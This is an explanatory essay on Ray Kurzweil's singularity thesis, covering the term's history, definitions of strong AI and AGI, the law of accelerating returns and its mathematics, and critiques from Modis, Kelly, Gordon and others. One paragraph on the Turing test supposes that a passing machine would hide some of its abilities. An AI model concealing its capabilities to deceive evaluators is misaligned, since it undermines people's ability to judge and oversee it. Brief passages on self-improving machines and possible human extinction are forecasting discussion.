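# Kurzweil's singularity thesis and the debate over strong AI

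## What the singularity and strong AI mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machines more intelligent than any person drive technical change too fast for people to follow. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor born in 1948. He made his career in pattern recognition, the part of computing that picks out letters, words and other regularities in raw data. He led work on the first software that could read print in any normal typeface, and in 1976 he unveiled a machine that read text aloud to blind people. He has worked at Google since 2012. He develops the argument for the singularity in five books: *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), *How to Create a Mind* (2012) and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

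Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means roughly that nobody will be able to tell it from a human being in a typed conversation. By 2045, he expects people to have merged with machines and multiplied their intelligence millions of times over. He published the 2029 date in 1999 and the 2045 date in 2005, and he stood by both in 2024. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls human-level machine intelligence a mere precursor to the Singularity. In his account, the Singularity comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that an unaided human mind cannot keep up.

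Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity has changed a little over the years. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described technological change so fast and deep that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his 2005 book, defined the Singularity as a period in which the pace of change permanently transforms human life. In 2024 he used the word for an event in which people merge with AI by extending their brains with layers of virtual neurons that run on remote computers. Machines could advance very quickly while people stayed as they are, so Kurzweil needs a separate argument that rapid change leads to a merger.

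None of these versions involves infinity, though the word suggests it. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined and near which it may grow without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. A measure of technology that rose in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T a fixed year, would pass any given number before year T. Kurzweil's curves are either exponential, such as 2^t, or double exponential, such as 2^(2^t), in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Both kinds climb steeply but have a finite value on every date. He therefore calls the word a metaphor in *The Singularity is Nearer*, apt because it "captures our inability to comprehend such a radical shift" with the minds we have now.

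### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" first appeared in this connection in a memorial essay for John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann, and the sentence mentions neither computers nor intelligence. It comes directly after a passage about von Neumann's worry that civilisation might one day lose interest in abstract science.

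Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" with superhuman minds. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first on the subject. In the passage quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his concern was professional, because the prospect of superhuman minds prevented novelists who wanted to extrapolate honestly from writing about the far future.

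Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set the idea out at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He defined the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He also borrowed from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, acceleration would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He noted that von Neumann still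 seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

Kurzweil traces the idea to the same origins but returns the emphasis to acceleration. In *The Six Epochs* he credits von Neumann with the insight that human progress is exponential. Ulam's sentence supports a weaker reading, since progress can accelerate without growing exponentially. The difference has large consequences because a forecaster can date events from an exponential curve, but not from the remark that progress is speeding up.

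### Three claims under one name

By 2007 the word "singularity" had come to cover several ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, separated them into three schools of thought in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the research group he had founded. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. People who expect the next ten years to bring roughly as much change as the last ten hold what Kurzweil calls the "intuitive linear" view. The strong version of the claim holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when a machine of a given ability will arrive. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as an advocate of this school.

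The event horizon view is that the future becomes hard to predict once there are minds better than human ones. Human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and better minds would make a future that differs in kind from anything in the past. The strong version is that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play chess at its level. Yudkowsky lists only Vinge under this heading, but Vinge was less strict in practice. His 1993 paper discusses at length what might follow the singularity, including human extinction and human-like minds that serve as components of larger ones, and he thought that people could improve their guesses by asking what a mind superior in kind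 would be like.

According to the intelligence explosion thesis, intelligence produces technology, and once technology produces greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, much as each fission in a critical mass of uranium sets off more than one other. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and continues until it reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky counts Good and himself among the thesis's proponents.

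The core claims support one another, but the strong ones contradict each other about the kind of forecast that Kurzweil makes. Suppose that someone extends the present curve of computer progress to 2099, well past the arrival of machines smarter than people. The strong horizon claim implies that this is illegitimate, because the later part of the curve depends on decisions by minds that no human can predict. The strong explosion claim implies that the result is too low, because the curve describes what human engineers achieved and their successors would work far faster. Kurzweil nonetheless forecasts that by the end of this century the nonbiological part of civilisation's intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. He adds that this civilisation will still be human, and that machines will look after people who choose to remain as they are.

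In the questions and answers to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that we can use abstract reasoning to make general statements about life after 2045, just as physicists draw conclusions about black holes although nobody has been inside one. Chess gives this argument some support, since a weak player cannot name Deep Blue's next move but can confidently predict that it will win. Much therefore depends on whether a forecast about the late twenty-first century is more like predicting the move or predicting the result. In 2024 Kurzweil conceded that "we cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity".

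Kurzweil treats the intelligence explosion as part of his curve of accelerating progress. In *The Six Epochs*, he agrees with doubters that unaided humans will eventually think too slowly to sustain the acceleration, but replies that machines will then take over the work. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom a calendar year would be like a millennium. They would use part of that time to make themselves more intelligent still, which would keep the acceleration going.

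Kurzweil and Vinge disagree about how fast events would move. Kurzweil expects machines to reach human level in 2029 and the Singularity to follow sixteen years later, in 2045. Vinge asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after superhuman machines arrived, and said that he could compare it only with the rise of humankind. If events moved at Vinge's pace, Kurzweil's two dates would nearly coincide.

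The term "singularity" is still ambiguous, despite Yudkowsky's attempt to clarify it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and described the transition as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Yudkowsky's scheme would class this as accelerating change. In Vinge's sense of the term, whether the singularity had arrived would depend on whether people's models of the future had stopped working.

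### Strong AI and its neighbours

"Strong AI" also has two meanings. Kurzweil uses the phrase for a machine that equals or exceeds human ability in every area. He contrasts it with narrow AI, which matches people at one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the thesis that running a suitable program is enough for a computer to have a mind and literally understand things. He contrasted it with weak AI, the view that computer programs are no more than useful tools for studying the mind.

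A machine might argue cases in court, teach children to read, run a laboratory and do every other human job as well as the best professionals, yet understand nothing. It would be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense but not in Searle's. If no program could be better than the machine's, its lack of understanding would show that the thesis Searle calls strong AI is false. Conversely, a program with a slight but real understanding of one small subject would support the barest form of that thesis, but it would not be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense.

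Most researchers now use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for roughly what Kurzweil calls strong AI, a system that performs about as well as humans on most intellectual tasks. This definition doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. A system might equal an average office worker at most written tasks but fall well short of a leading surgeon or physicist, so two people can agree on everything it does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

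Superintelligence, a further step, means intelligence far above that of the most capable humans in nearly every field. Vinge distinguished two ways a mind might reach it. The first, which he called weak superhumanity, is a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster. The second is a mind that differs in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would produce a single human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the fast version.

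Kurzweil's marker for human-level ability is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge converses by text with a machine and a human and must tell which is which; the machine passes if the judge cannot. Kurzweil points out that Turing did not specify how to run the test. Its difficulty depends heavily on those details, from very easy if a casual judge makes small talk for a few minutes to very hard if a specialist who knows where machines tend to fail asks questions for hours. Kurzweil has a bet on the test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and the rules they wrote for it are much more demanding than those of other versions.

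Kurzweil believes that passing a valid test would show that a machine has human command of language and common sense. He adds that the machine would have to hide some of its abilities, since answering any mathematical problem instantly would give it away. He therefore expects that by the time a machine can imitate a human in every respect, it will be far beyond the best humans in most fields. The test examines only what the machine writes, so it measures strong AI in Kurzweil's sense. Searle and his critics dispute whether passing would also show that the machine understands.

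### The thesis in five premises

Kurzweil's books run to many hundreds of pages, and *The Six Epochs* alone lists 37 principles. The argument comes down to five steps.

1. Technical progress accelerates. Each generation of tools helps people to make the next, so the rate of progress itself rises. In 2005 Kurzweil had the overall rate doubling every decade and the power of information technology doubling about every year.
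2. Cheap hardware will match the brain's computing capacity. He put the requirement at about ten quadrillion (10^16) calculations per second and expected that much computing to cost around $1,000 by 2020.
3. Researchers can find the software of intelligence. Brain scanners would reveal how each region of the brain works, and engineers would have effective models of all of them by the mid-2020s. Hardware and software together would then produce a machine able to pass the Turing test by the end of that decade.
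4. Machines at human level will go on to surpass it. Their signals travel millions of times faster than those in nerves, they can copy skills directly from one another, and they can rewrite their own designs.
5. People will merge with machines, and the result will on balance be good. Robots the size of blood cells will link neurons to computers, lengthen life and help to end poverty and pollution.

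Of these claims, acceleration is the one Kurzweil uses to set his dates. Its critics argue that every technology eventually levels off, or that each new discovery takes more research than the one before. If they are right, human-level machines may still arrive, but Kurzweil loses his reason for expecting them by 2029.

One objection to the hardware claim is that Kurzweil has underestimated the brain. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's raw power within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than is generally believed. If so, the computers of the time might have fallen short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware that doubled in power every year would take about 33 years to close that gap. Vinge also considered the possibility that hardware progress would level off before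 matching the brain, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

Critics make a weaker and a stronger objection to the software claim. Some neuroscientists and engineers hold that the brain is too intricate for anyone to decode on Kurzweil's timetable, which is again an objection to the date. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argues that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no program could reach. If he is right, computers will never have some human abilities, however long the timetable.

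Other critics accept that machines may reach human-level intelligence but dispute what would follow. Further gains in intelligence might become increasingly hard to find or depend on slow physical experiments, and either would weaken the argument that human-level machines will lead to superhuman ones. People who expect a catastrophe usually accept that argument, which is why they are alarmed, but reject the claim that the outcome will be good. Kurzweil partly agrees with them, writing in *The Singularity is Nearer* that if humanity fails to manage these technologies, "our very survival is in question".

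Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Even if it succeeds completely, the first four premises could still hold, because they concern what machines can do. Vinge nevertheless grouped Searle with Penrose, and wrote that if either critique is valid there might never be a singularity. That follows from Penrose's critique, which denies machines an ability, but it follows from Searle's only if a machine must understand in order to outperform people. Searle's argument bears more directly on the merger. If running a program does not make a mind, a person who replaced more and more of the brain with software might at some point cease to exist, even if the software went on talking convincingly.

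## The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his first premise on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. It holds that in any evolutionary process, including technology, the methods produced at one stage help to create the next. The "returns" of the process, meaning its speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power, therefore rise exponentially. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with the pace accelerating across both. Primitive cells took billions of years to develop, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the first tools tens of thousands. By the year 1000 a major technical change took only a century or two, and the World Wide Web spread within a few years.

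As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, which creates a second feedback loop. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technique can sustain exponential growth. A paradigm, his word for one method of solving a problem, follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the method nears its limit. Engineers then move to another method, which starts its own S-curve, and the successive curves together form the overall exponential. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, explains why the next method tends to be ready in time. As the old one matures, research money flows towards its possible successors, one of which usually already works in some niche. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no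 smaller and still keep a vacuum inside. By then, around 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios.

The familiar objection is that exponential growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two nearly unlimited resources: the growing stock of tools and designs that each stage passes to the next, and the variety of the surroundings, from genetic mutations to changing markets. He grants that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but in his models computation does not approach that limit this century. He has hardly changed the argument since, and reprinted the law in nearly the same words in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a collection for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*.

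### Five paradigms and 49 machines

His main evidence comes from computing. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so Kurzweil estimated that computing power quadrupled in that time, which amounts to doubling every year. In 2001 he expected this shrinking, known as Moore's law, to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide.

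To argue that computing would keep improving anyway, he looked at what came before the chip. He plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators of the kind the US census used in 1890, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, the only paradigm that Moore's law describes.

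Kurzweil plotted the computing power that a dollar could buy on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His points curved upwards because the doubling time shrank, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and one year by the end of the century. He expected a sixth paradigm, circuits stacked in three dimensions, to replace flat chips.

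### The model

Kurzweil's mathematical model of the trend has two main variables. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to the power available:

V = C1·W

dW/dt = C2·V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W0·e^(C1·C2·t), and V also grows exponentially. The doubling time in this model is constant, but in the data it had shrunk from three years to one.

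Kurzweil therefore adds N, the amount that people spend on computing, which he takes to grow exponentially as N0·e^(at). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, which is power per dollar multiplied by dollars, so dW/dt = C2·N·V. Writing k for C1·C2·N0 turns this into dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W, and the solution is

W = W0·exp((k/a)(e^(at) − 1)).

This is a double exponential, with a growth rate of k·e^(at). The essay instead makes W proportional to (C3^(C6·t))^(C7·t), which simplifies to C3^(C6·C7·t²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, rather than by a fixed percentage as in a double exponential. The mistake is only in the algebra, and Kurzweil's assumptions do lead to double exponential growth.

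The assumptions are more open to question. Kurzweil calls the first one conservative, since separate innovations multiply each other's effects. But if V rose as some power p of W, the model without spending would become dW/dt = k·W^p, where k now stands for the combined constants. Growth would then be exponential only if p were exactly 1. If p is less than 1, so that each addition to knowledge helps a little less than the last, W grows only as a power of time. If p is greater than 1, W reaches infinity at a finite date, which is the mathematical singularity that Kurzweil says he does not predict. Exponentially rising spending would produce ordinary exponential growth when p is less than 1, but nothing faster. Spending on computing also cannot outgrow the economy for ever. Economists have tried to measure whether research gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

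Kurzweil fits the twentieth-century data with a formula that is a true double exponential:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6·3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table gives the values that follow from it, with the doubling time at each date.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
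| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2.3 × 10^58 | 4 months |

The formula agrees well with the doubling times Kurzweil reports, giving an average of 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966. The last two rows are extrapolations that depend on a steady shortening of the doubling time, which no engineer had yet achieved when he wrote. Kurzweil also notes that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he puts at less than a hundredth of the cost of conventional ones, so the figures before and after 2000 count slightly different things.

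### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil measures the overall rate of technological progress by how quickly one paradigm replaces another. He reasoned that because this rate doubles every decade, the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and that the first 100 years' worth would take only 25 calendar years.

Both numbers come from a shortcut that counts each decade at the rate of progress reached by its end. The first decade, at twice the starting rate, counts as 20 years of progress, the second, at four times, counts as 40, and so on up to 1,024 times for the tenth. The total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. The first half of the third decade adds 40 years to the 60 from the first two, which makes a century of progress in exactly 25 years.

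But the rate reaches double its starting value only at the end of the first decade. If it rises smoothly, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, about 14,800 years, and a century of progress takes about 30 years. Kurzweil believes the doubling time is also shrinking, which could produce the larger figures, but his numbers match the shortcut without that assumption. The ratio between the two centuries is the same with either method, because a century contains ten doublings and so each would bring 1,024 times the progress of the one before.

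A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a year of progress. If progress is measured in doublings of the computing power that $1,000 buys, Kurzweil's formula gives 48 for the twentieth century and 163 for the twenty-first, only 3.4 times as many. If it is measured as the absolute gain in computing power, the ratio is many orders of magnitude larger than 1,024. His figure of 20,000 years depends instead on how fast paradigms replace one another. His evidence for that rate is how quickly people adopted past inventions and how closely the major events of history follow one another.

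In *Appendix L* of one of his own books, the historian Michael Bess objects that no process can go on like this. Kurzweil holds that the twentieth century amounts to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. Bess takes him to mean that the same amount of progress will then take fourteen years, then seven, and so on, and finds the result absurd. If the intervals did keep halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite around 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, successive portions of this size take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The sum of these intervals grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite. Bess's underlying objection, that exponential growth is unsustainable in practice, still needs an answer.

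### Exponentials and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, has pressed that complaint hardest. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains:

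X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

Here M is the ceiling, t0 the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before t0, the curve is practically indistinguishable from an exponential. When growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds it by p/(1 − p), which is 11 per cent at a tenth of the ceiling and 100 per cent at the midpoint. Modis thinks most people would agree that the curves have diverged once the gap reaches 15 per cent, which happens at about 13 per cent of the ceiling. A forecaster with only early data therefore cannot infer the ceiling from the shape of the curve.

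Modis also attacks Kurzweil's "knee", the point where an exponential curve seems to turn sharply upwards. An exponential has no such point. It is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and on an ordinary chart the apparent knee moves when the vertical scale changes. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, accepts the mathematics but argues that the same growth matters more at some levels than at others. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, but the same proportional growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world. This is a fair answer, but it means that a forecaster must get the date of the Singularity from some outside threshold, such as the computing power of a brain, rather than from the curve.

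Modis argues that the knee implies a limit on further growth. He reinterprets it as the time when a growing technology begins to affect society seriously, and says this cannot happen before the technology reaches about a tenth of its final size. He places the knee at between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling for US oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and world population. That would leave room for at most a fourteenfold increase, far too little for a Singularity. Computing as a whole does not fit this rule, however. Codebreaking machines had serious effects in the Second World War, and Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings of performance between the first programmable computers and 2001, a more than four-billionfold increase.

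In Kurzweil's account, a new S-curve replaces each exhausted one. Modis's better argument is that these small curves sit inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil does not deny that there is a final ceiling. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of predictions of long-term technological change, he maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. This narrows the dispute but makes it harder to settle, because neither man can tell from the curve where the ceiling is.

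*Making AI Inevitable* adds that S-curve forecasts deserve as much suspicion as exponential ones, and Modis's own record supports this. In 2012 he held that internet use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 per cent of the population. He expected it to level off at 33 per cent within ten years outside the United States and the European Union, though he allowed that it would rise again once poorer countries had the infrastructure. More than nine in ten Americans now use the internet, as do well over half of the people in the rest of the world. Modis also fitted a single S-curve to cumulative US oil production, which implies that annual output falls permanently after its peak. But annual output rose again after hydraulic fracturing opened up new deposits, and in 2018 it passed the record set in 1970. The arrival of a new method is much what Kurzweil's law would lead one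 to expect.

### The milestone chart

Kurzweil supports his claim that acceleration is much older than computing with a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

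The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. A smooth line proves little if one author chooses both the events and the gaps between them. Kurzweil answered with a second chart, made from the lists of 15 independent sources, and these events also fell near a straight line. This answers the charge that he selected events to suit his thesis, but it does not rule out a bias common to all the sources. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, has pointed out that people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, which could create an illusion of acceleration. For example, an encyclopaedia may list the telephone and the radio separately but cover ten thousand years of improvements to stone tools in one line. If all 15 sources shared this bias, their lists would show similar acceleration even if none had occurred.

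Kevin Drum, a blogger who shared Kurzweil's view of AI, raised another objection in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). He noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. He extended it to the previous month and found that epoch-making inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, took the argument further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay for his online book *The Technium*. He argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and it would have pointed to a singularity in 1800, because any chart that measures time backwards from the present will point to the present.

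In Drum's examples, major inventions came several thousand years apart 10,000 years ago and a few decades apart a century ago. In each case, the gap is roughly a third of the time left before the present. If the gap is always the same fraction c of the time left before the chart's date, T, then events arrive at a rate of 1/(c(T − t)) at time t. Infinitely many of them would have to happen before T. The formula therefore has a mathematical singularity on whatever date the author drew the chart.

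The straight line also differs from the curve in the law. Kurzweil says the rate of progress doubles every decade. If it had always done so, the gap between inventions would have been 2^1000 times as long 10,000 years ago as it is today. He avoids this by saying that the doubling time has been shrinking, but then the straight line is not evidence for any particular doubling time.

Kelly overstates one point. The downward slope does reflect either real acceleration or the habits of people who make lists, because great events that came at regular intervals, say one every thousand years, would form a level line. He is right about the date, since moving the present back from 2000 to 1800 changes the age of a million-year-old event by 0.02 per cent, too little to see on the chart. Franklin's line would have differed from Kurzweil's only over the last few centuries.

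In his replies to Drum and Kelly, Kurzweil agreed that nobody should extend a line on such a chart. He said it was meant only to show that evolution and technology had sped up in the past. Extrapolation requires an ordinary time axis, and even then the forecaster must check that the methods behind the trend will not level off. This answers Kelly's objection, but it also means that the chart cannot be used to predict dates. It is a weaker reply to Drum, who extended the line over thirty years that had already passed. Those years did not bring an epoch-making invention every week, so the line did not accurately describe the recent past.

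Modis's early research supplied much of the milestone data that Kurzweil used. Modis assigned each of 27 milestones a complexity inversely proportional to the time before the next one. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) presents both an exponential and a logistic fit to these values. The logistic curve stood at 50.1 per cent of its ceiling in 1990, so if that fit is right, the pace of change has already peaked.

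The two fits imply very different futures. In his 2012 chapter, Modis calculated that the exponential predicted more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. By any ordinary count, that did not happen. In 2021 he added that twenty years had passed without a milestone comparable to the transistor or nuclear energy, whereas the exponential trend would have produced five. ChatGPT appeared the following year. The language models people have used since then could count as one milestone, several or none, depending on who makes the list. The milestones are therefore a poor way to choose between the curves, although they count against the simple exponential.

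### Whether a new paradigm always arrives

Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, rejects this style of argument. In 2008 he wrote that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, and pointed to the domed cities and jet-pack commuters of his childhood. Kurzweil can answer, correctly, that he starts from measurements of the past century of computing, but he has no such measurements for future paradigms. When he wrote in 2001 that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain, researchers had made nanotubes work in laboratories, but nobody had built such a device or knew what it would cost. Pinker's objection applies to this step from a method that has reached its limits to one that is still mostly hypothetical.

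The record of aircraft speeds shows how extrapolating from past S-curves to another can fail. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay that mostly criticises people who expect AI progress to level off soon, describes three or four generations of aircraft engine, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Each replaced the last as it reached its limit, as Kurzweil's law predicts. The series ended with ramjets, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. That record still stands because nobody had enough economic or political reason to pay for anything faster, so a forecaster in the 1960s who expected another S-curve would have been wrong.

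Forecasters also make the opposite error, predicting slowdowns that don't come. According to Astral Codex Ten, official projections repeatedly showed the growth of solar power levelling off, but it kept growing. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to data from METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, and projected a slowdown. The next model released beat the projection. The Astral Codex Ten essay recommends that someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it has already lasted. More exactly, a trend that is A years old has an A/(A + x) chance of lasting another x years.

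Kurzweil's computing trend was about a century old in 2001. By this rule it had roughly a 70 per cent chance of lasting until 2045. Those are good odds, but much lower than a law would give. Even that estimate is too high, because he chose computing after it had already survived four changes of paradigm. Someone who had listed promising technologies in 1900 and followed them all would have found some that kept improving, like computing, and others that levelled off, like aircraft.

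Kurzweil's mechanism gives a reason to expect that a new computing method is more likely to appear than by luck alone. An industry that earns a great deal from faster machines will pay to search for a new method when progress with the old one slows, and computing has had far more paying customers than supersonic flight. But funding the search cannot ensure that physics allows another method, or that the new method will be cheap enough when the old one stops improving.

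The word "paradigm" is also loose enough to make the law hard to prove wrong. A recent update of Kurzweil's plot takes its last seven points from Nvidia's graphics processors, which gain much of their speed by doing many calculations in parallel. These processors are integrated circuits, Kurzweil's fifth paradigm, so one could say that the fifth paradigm has lasted past the date he gave for its end. He had described the sixth as massively parallel computing in three dimensions, so one could also say that the parallel half of it has arrived. If either answer counts as a success, the claim that a new paradigm always arrives predicts very little.

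In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil sets a stricter standard. The forecaster must show that the methods needed to continue a trend are available and will not level off. The law cannot meet that requirement on its own. Each time a paradigm runs out, someone has to identify the next method, show that it already works somewhere, and estimate what it will cost.

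## Whether growth and research are speeding up

Kurzweil applies his law to technology in general, so evidence for it should also appear outside computing. Economists would look for it in productivity, meaning output per hour of work, and in how much progress researchers make for a given effort.

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the US economy could grow faster than about 3.5 per cent a year, the most that policy makers then thought possible without causing inflation. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, compares this rough forecast with the record. Between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5 per cent in only two years: 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil had also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the one that began about seven years after his forecast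 was the deepest since the Great Depression.

### The productivity record

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that the fastest progress is behind us. *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) argues that electricity, the combustion engine, running water and the other great inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed life more than anything since. Gordon's main evidence is total factor productivity, the part of output that economists cannot explain by the amount of labour and capital used. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) plots his estimates by decade. Growth in total factor productivity rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and dropped sharply after 1970. It was about 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2014.

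Freddie deBoer's *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* makes a similar case from infant mortality. In 1900 about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday. By 1970 the number was about 20, and it is now slightly below 6. He concludes that earlier generations made most of the progress, which is true of the number of lives saved. But the death rate fell by about 2.3 per cent a year in both periods, a steady exponential improvement that supports neither a slowdown nor an acceleration.

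The newest figures show faster productivity growth than those Gordon had. US productivity outside farming rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Hourly output would double in 47 years at the old rate and in 32 at the new one.

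It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to AI. Economists quoted by ColoradoBiz in early 2026 thought that investment in AI was raising output while hiring slowed. But the 2.2 per cent average covers a period that began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. Quarterly rates also vary too much to settle the question. The annualised rate was 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, after a revision by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6 per cent in the third. A rate of 2.2 per cent is close to the average since the late 1940s, so it would be a recovery rather than something new.

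Kurzweil conceded in 2024 that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, and called this a puzzle. His explanation is that official statistics miss most of the value of information technology. MIT paid $3.1 million in 1963 for a computer he used as a student. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful, but adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output. Many online services are free and add only their advertising revenue. Kurzweil values the time Americans spend on social media at the minimum wage or more, which puts the benefit at over $1 trillion a year, compared with about $36 billion in advertising revenue.

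Even if his estimate is right, the missing output is too small to hide an acceleration. The missing trillion dollars was slightly less than 5 per cent of the roughly $21 trillion the US economy produced in 2019. Spread over the fifteen years or so in which social media became widespread, it adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which would raise the 2007 to 2019 rate from 1.5 per cent to about 1.8. The estimate is probably also too high, because it counts the full value of the hours people spend on social media, when they would otherwise have spent many of those hours watching television or seeing friends. Earlier statistics also left things out, such as free radio and much of the value of antibiotics.

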